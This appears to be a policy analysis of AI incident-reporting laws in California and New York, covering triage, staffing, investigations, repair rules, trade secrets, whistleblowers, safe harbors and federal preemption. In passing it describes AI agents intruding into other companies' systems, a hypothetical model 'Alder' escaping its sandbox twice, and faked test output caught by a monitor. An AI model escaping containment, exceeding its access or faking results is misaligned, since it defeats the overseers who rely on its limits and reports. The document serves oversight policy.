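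Neither method works well for agents built on open models, which anyone can run on their own machines. Matias and Zhang report that hundreds of thousands of agent tools were in circulation by early 2026 and that half of the downloaded ones were designed for unconstrained environments. Most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. If no frontier developer recognizes the traffic, the agency at least knows to look elsewhere.

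### A short first notice

California and New York require their reporting forms to cover only what happened, when, why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. That is a good length for a first notice, but the answers don't help an official much in deciding what to do next. The official also needs to know whether the event is still going on, who else might be affected, whether the company has saved the evidence, and whom to phone at night. Neither statute limits the form to the required questions, so both offices could probably add these.

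The company should also have to update its report, as signatories of the EU's Code do at least every four weeks. If updates are optional, as they are in both states, the company's first guess about the cause may remain the official account.

Members of the public can also file reports, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) and Counsel Stack's copy of California's law. Hugging Face could therefore have told California about the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. But the offices must review reports from developers, while reviewing reports from the public is optional. Hugging Face, the victim, had the earliest information in July, so the offices should treat victims' reports the same way as developers' reports.

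California's law also encourages companies to report incidents involving models below its computing threshold. That provision would cover the smaller Anthropic model involved in one of the summer's intrusions if the intrusion otherwise counted as a critical safety incident.

The most urgent notices may not reach the specialists. A company could meet either state's 24-hour rule for imminent dangers by phoning local police with no AI expertise, and Cal OES might not receive its report for another two weeks. Both states should require the company to copy the AI office on the 24-hour notice.

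### Sorting reports by urgency

The Carnegie report lists the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. NASA's aviation system can take a few working days to screen a report, which is fine for a badly painted runway sign but too slow for an agent that is still inside someone's network. A simple scheme for AI could look like this:

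| Situation | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|
| It is still happening | An agent has access to a hospital supplier's systems | Phone the company at once and warn the victim |
| It could soon happen again | A contained breakout with an untested patch | Phone the same day and ask for a test of the patch |
| Others may have the same flaw | A weakness in widely used sandbox software | Warn other developers within days |
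| None of these | Faked test output that a monitor caught | Record it and look for patterns every month |

The second row is the case of Alder, the imaginary developer whose model broke out on February 3 and again on February 20 because the patch was inadequate. After the first breakout, an official could usefully have phoned Alder to ask one question, whether it had let the model try to get past the patch. The call would take ten minutes, but the official would have to know enough to ask the question and to recognize an evasive answer.

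### An illustrative staffing calculation

The number of staff an agency needs depends on how many reports arrive and how many need investigating. Suppose that reading, logging and following up a report takes 4 hours, that an investigation takes another 150, and that one employee works 1,600 hours a year. The 150 hours is close to the time three outside researchers spent at OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion (six days each, or 144 hours in total at eight hours a day). The other inputs are invented.

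Handling *N* reports a year, of which a share *s* need investigation, takes *N* × (4 + 150*s*) hours. The table converts these hours into full-time employees.

| Reports a year | 2% investigated | 10% investigated | 25% investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 5.2 |
| 700 | 3.1 | 8.3 | 18.2 |
| 7,000 | 31 | 83 | 182 |

Frontier developers would send roughly seven hundred reports a year if each filed a hundred. Eight or nine people could handle that if one report in ten needed an investigation. If the law also covered businesses that build or use AI agents, the total might be closer to seven thousand, and no state has planned an office large enough to handle that many.

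Staffing needs depend heavily on the share of reports that need investigating. An agency that receives 200 reports, a quarter of them serious, needs more staff than one that receives 700, of which 2 percent are serious. Lowering the reporting threshold mostly adds minor events, so the workload should grow more slowly than the number of reports if officials are willing to close minor cases quickly.

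The estimate depends most on how long an investigation takes. METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic took two and a half full-time staff about eleven weeks, or around 1,100 hours. If each investigation took that long, handling 700 reports and investigating a tenth of them would require about 50 people instead of eight. The estimate also assumes that work is spread evenly over the year, but in July and August 2026 three companies disclosed intrusions within a few weeks. A small office would need an arrangement to borrow experts at such times.

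### Who investigates

GovAI recommends mandatory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The EU doesn't require them, although signatories of the Code must analyze the causes themselves. OpenAI invited outsiders in July, but only within agreed limits. If an agency had appointed the investigators and chosen the questions, they could have asked about the warnings in May. Investigators would need the right to copy logs and interview staff. The company should be able to object to publishing a security detail, but not to publishing a conclusion.

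California may soon have people to appoint. In September, Newsom signed a law on independent verification organizations. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes these organizations as having enough technical expertise to review AI models objectively for safety risks. A second law creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Newsom ordered agencies to carry out both laws quickly, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). In New York, a proposed successor to the state's law would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and give regulators more authority to scrutinize how companies develop models, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

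Auditors aren't necessarily good accident investigators. An organization that certified Alder's sandbox in December would have a strong reason in February to blame an accident on bad luck. The agency should therefore choose an investigator that hasn't worked for the company recently, which may be difficult while so few organizations are qualified.

### Getting the problem fixed

GovAI's last recommendation is that developers plan fixes for failures, that someone check whether they made those fixes, and that the lessons reach the whole industry. The reporting provisions in California and New York don't give either office the power to demand a fix. Officials who learn from a report that a fix is inadequate can do little except pass the report on.

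Newsom's November recommendations go much further. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. A shutdown order would have been useful on February 20, when Alder's model was inside another company's systems, but excessive on February 3, when the model was already back in its sandbox and Alder mostly needed someone to insist on a better patch.

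An ordinary repair rule would cover far more cases. The company would tell the agency which control failed, who is responsible for fixing it, when the repair will be finished and what test will show whether it worked. The agency would keep the case open until the repair passed that test, run by someone outside the repair team. For a contained breakout, this might take a week and cost little compared with the training run it delayed.

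The existing laws also do little to spread lessons among developers. California's annual report will contain anonymized, aggregated information, and New York's will also recommend changes to the law. Both reports could help legislators, but a developer whose sandbox has the same flaw as Alder's needs to know before the following January.

The offices could send short technical warnings to the other developers instead. The statutes let the offices pass reports to various parts of government but don't mention other companies, so an office would probably have to write its own warning and leave out anything that only the reporting company could have known. A warning such as "Check whether agents can write to shared log storage" would give an engineer enough to act on and reveal very little about whose agents had done it.

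### Confidentiality and trade secrets

Both states exempt incident reports, and summaries of risk from internal use, from their public-records laws. Both must also take precautions to limit who sees reports related to internal use and to protect those reports from unauthorized access. Neither reporting section has an equivalent rule for other incident reports, although a report about a released model can contain an equally dangerous description of an unrepaired flaw.

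The safest way to protect such details is not to collect them. In its first notice, a company can report that a flaw exists and how serious it is, while keeping the working exploit on its own computers, where an official can inspect it. The office should encrypt whatever it does store to the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers, because relying on the older ones would be careless after the December announcement of weaknesses in current cryptography.

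Secrecy from the public is a separate problem. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, examined drafts of four state bills that let developers remove trade secrets from their published safety documents. Legally, almost any information can qualify as a trade secret if the company keeps it secret and the secrecy is commercially valuable. This could include the mere fact that a model has reached a certain capability.

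Hattingh warns that a company could make a legitimate redaction that leaves the public unable to judge a risk, for example by removing a testing method that competitors could copy from a one-line description. A company could also redact something that isn't a trade secret, knowing that nobody would check. Hattingh proposes an exception for information the public needs to understand catastrophic risks, and a procedure in which the attorney general reviews redactions and can challenge them after hearing from the company. Chemical-safety law already works somewhat like this.

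His argument was about safety documents that companies publish, but it also applies to incident reports. The annual reports in both states must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets. A company could argue that its sandbox design is a trade secret and that any account of how the sandbox failed would reveal it. Readers would then learn very little from the annual report.

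States also have a constitutional reason to settle this early. Trade secrets count as property, so a government that publishes them may owe compensation under the Fifth Amendment. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court based its decision on what the company could reasonably expect. The Environmental Protection Agency could owe compensation for publishing pesticide data that Monsanto submitted under a promise of secrecy, but not for publishing data submitted after the promise ended. If California and New York accept reports for five years under a broad promise of secrecy, they may be unable to publish those reports later without compensating the companies, even if the law changes. The reporting forms could avoid this by stating from the start that the office may publish the causes of an incident once the company has fixed them.

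### Sharing filings among states

Most states have no frontier AI law and would receive no information from either office by default. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending confidential filings to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. DIGIT is well placed to do this because it belongs to a financial regulator and its statute lets it send incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities."

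The proposal is inexpensive and could start quickly, but New York's secrecy rules don't bind agencies in other states. New York's law exempts a report it has shared from the state's own public-records act, but another state's act may have no such exemption. DIGIT would have to check each recipient's law or get a binding agreement before sending anything. Each additional copy also increases the risk of theft.

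It isn't clear that California could share its reports with New York in return. Its law allows incident reports to go to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies," and the last phrase most naturally means agencies of California. For most purposes, other states don't need the full reports. An emergency manager in Ohio, for example, wants to know which hospital software to disconnect, and a short warning from DIGIT would be enough for that. The full filing could stay in New York unless the other state was investigating.

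### Reports that nobody files

An office can easily see when a report was filed late, but not when a required report was never filed. Developers themselves may not know that they have an incident to report. Matias and Zhang note that, after OpenAI's disclosure, other developers quickly found similar incidents that they hadn't previously discovered or disclosed.

Checking logs at random wouldn't help much. Anthropic found three intrusions in about 141,000 logs. If each intrusion appeared in one log, an auditor who read 1,000 logs chosen at random would have had only a 2 percent chance of finding any of them. The auditor would have had to read about 29,000 logs for an even chance. It would be much better to require companies to search all their logs regularly for specific signs, such as connections to outside addresses from a test that was supposed to be offline. AI tools can do most of this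 searching.

The law could also require a company to sign a quarterly statement that it had made the search and reported everything it found. This wouldn't stop someone determined to lie, but a named executive would have to ask whether the statement was true, and a false statement would be easier to punish than silence. The agency could compare the statement with what the company tells the EU, its insurers and its investors.

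That leaves employees. Ganz and Koch explain that SB 53 protects all employees who report that their company is breaking the law or misleading people about catastrophic risk, but only staff whose work involves critical safety incidents are protected for reporting the danger itself. An engineer on another team who notices that a model has escaped would first have to work out whether they belong to that second group. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) also criticizes the late amendments that narrowed eligibility.

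Those amendments removed protections for outside testers, and a nondisclosure agreement can prevent them from warning anyone if a company ignores their findings. This gap is the easiest to justify closing because outside testers are among the few people who see unreleased models and whose careers don't depend on the developer. New York's final law left out the whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. The state attorney general's office has a portal for tech workers with information about dangerous AI development, but the portal itself doesn't protect them from being fired.

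People also have to believe that a warning will achieve something. Ganz and Koch cite a survey of frontier lab employees in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. This is weak evidence, because Koch founded the organization that ran the survey and the article doesn't say how many people answered. But an employee who risks a career to report a broken sandbox will reasonably want to know that whoever receives the report has the technical knowledge to understand it. The EU's AI Office has opened its own channel, and Ganz and Koch think some American insiders might prefer it.

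In both states, the attorney general can seek penalties for a missing incident report only from large developers. DIGIT can impose some penalties itself for disclosure and assessment violations, but not for missing incident reports. Because missing reports are so unlikely to be discovered, larger fines would probably do less than hiring people who can search logs.

### Protecting the report without excusing the harm

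GovAI recommends pilot programs for safe harbors, which limit the penalties or liability of companies that report early and candidly. The danger is that a company could injure someone, file a form and escape the consequences. Careful drafting can avoid this by protecting the act of reporting and leaving everything else alone. For example:

> The state may not seek a civil penalty for a violation that a developer first discloses in a report if the developer files the report on time and before learning of any official or press inquiry, preserves the relevant records, and completes the agreed repairs. A plaintiff may not use the report as evidence in a claim for damages. This section does not protect the underlying facts or records, and it does not limit any person's right to compensation or any prosecution for intentional conduct or false statements. A developer may not rely on this section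 twice for the same failure.

The condition about inquiries prevents a company from waiting to report until a journalist calls. The sentence on underlying facts matters most because, without it, a company could put all its damaging documents into its report and then claim that no court could look at them.

Suppose Alder reports the first breakout on February 6 and admits that it skipped a check its own safety framework required. California couldn't fine it for skipping the check. The patient who is injured in March could still sue, obtain the logs and question the engineers about what they knew in February, but couldn't use the report itself as evidence. When the model escapes again through nearly the same weakness, Alder can't claim the protection a second time for that failure.

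This clause gives companies less than they would like. A lawyer might still advise against filing, because the state could learn from a report which logs to ask for. Amodei doesn't want compliance with a federal law to protect companies from lawsuits at all, while Moran's bill would restrict the use of a report against the company that filed it. The clause is a compromise between these positions, and a pilot could show whether it changes behavior. There are too few companies for a useful statistical comparison, so it would be more informative, after two years, to count the reports that had described something the agency could not have learned from the news.

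### Overlapping duties and federal preemption

Once Illinois's reporting duties begin, one serious injury could require a report to DIGIT and two Illinois offices within 72 hours, another to Cal OES within 15 days, and possibly one to the EU's AI Office. New York's duties add to those under other laws, as the insurance publisher IRMI explains, so a report filed in California doesn't satisfy New York's requirements. A California safe harbor wouldn't bind New York's attorney general either, so a company might withhold information from California because New York could use the same facts against it.

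The extra paperwork is modest, since the three states use nearly the same definition and the first notice is short. Conflicting instructions are a bigger problem, because five offices may phone the same security team during an emergency and ask for different things. The agencies should agree in advance on one form and one lead office for each incident.

California and New York already have a way to defer to federal incident-reporting standards. Each state's receiving office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and companies can then opt to follow it instead of the state's rules. A company that opts in and then violates the federal standard also violates state law, so a designation could make even nonbinding federal guidance enforceable against that company.

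No current federal rule is an obvious candidate for designation. Both states require a designated rule to be aimed at catastrophic risk from AI, and the pending rule on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure isn't. Moran's bill would cover far more events than the state laws, but its seven-day deadline is stricter than California's and looser than New York's, so DIGIT would have to decide whether the bill as a whole was equivalent. New York would receive a copy of every incident report filed under a designated federal rule. California's law doesn't require copies, so Cal OES could end up not hearing about incidents at companies based in California.

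Preemption would take the choice away from the states. Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a light national framework and created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In September, a White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation." An executive order can't repeal a state law, so a court would have to strike the laws down or Congress would have to override them. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws on incident reporting.

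Reporting itself is less contested. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative-leaning think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A single federal office could also afford more specialists than three states working separately and pass urgent warnings to the agencies that defend government networks.

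The main risk is a gap between state and federal reporting. If a federal AI law canceled the state duties as soon as the president signed it, and the Commerce Department then took as long to write its rules as CISA has taken over the 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, no American office would have a right to incident reports in the meantime. DIGIT might also lose the fees that pay its staff. A preemption clause could avoid this by keeping the state duties in force until the federal office starts accepting reports.
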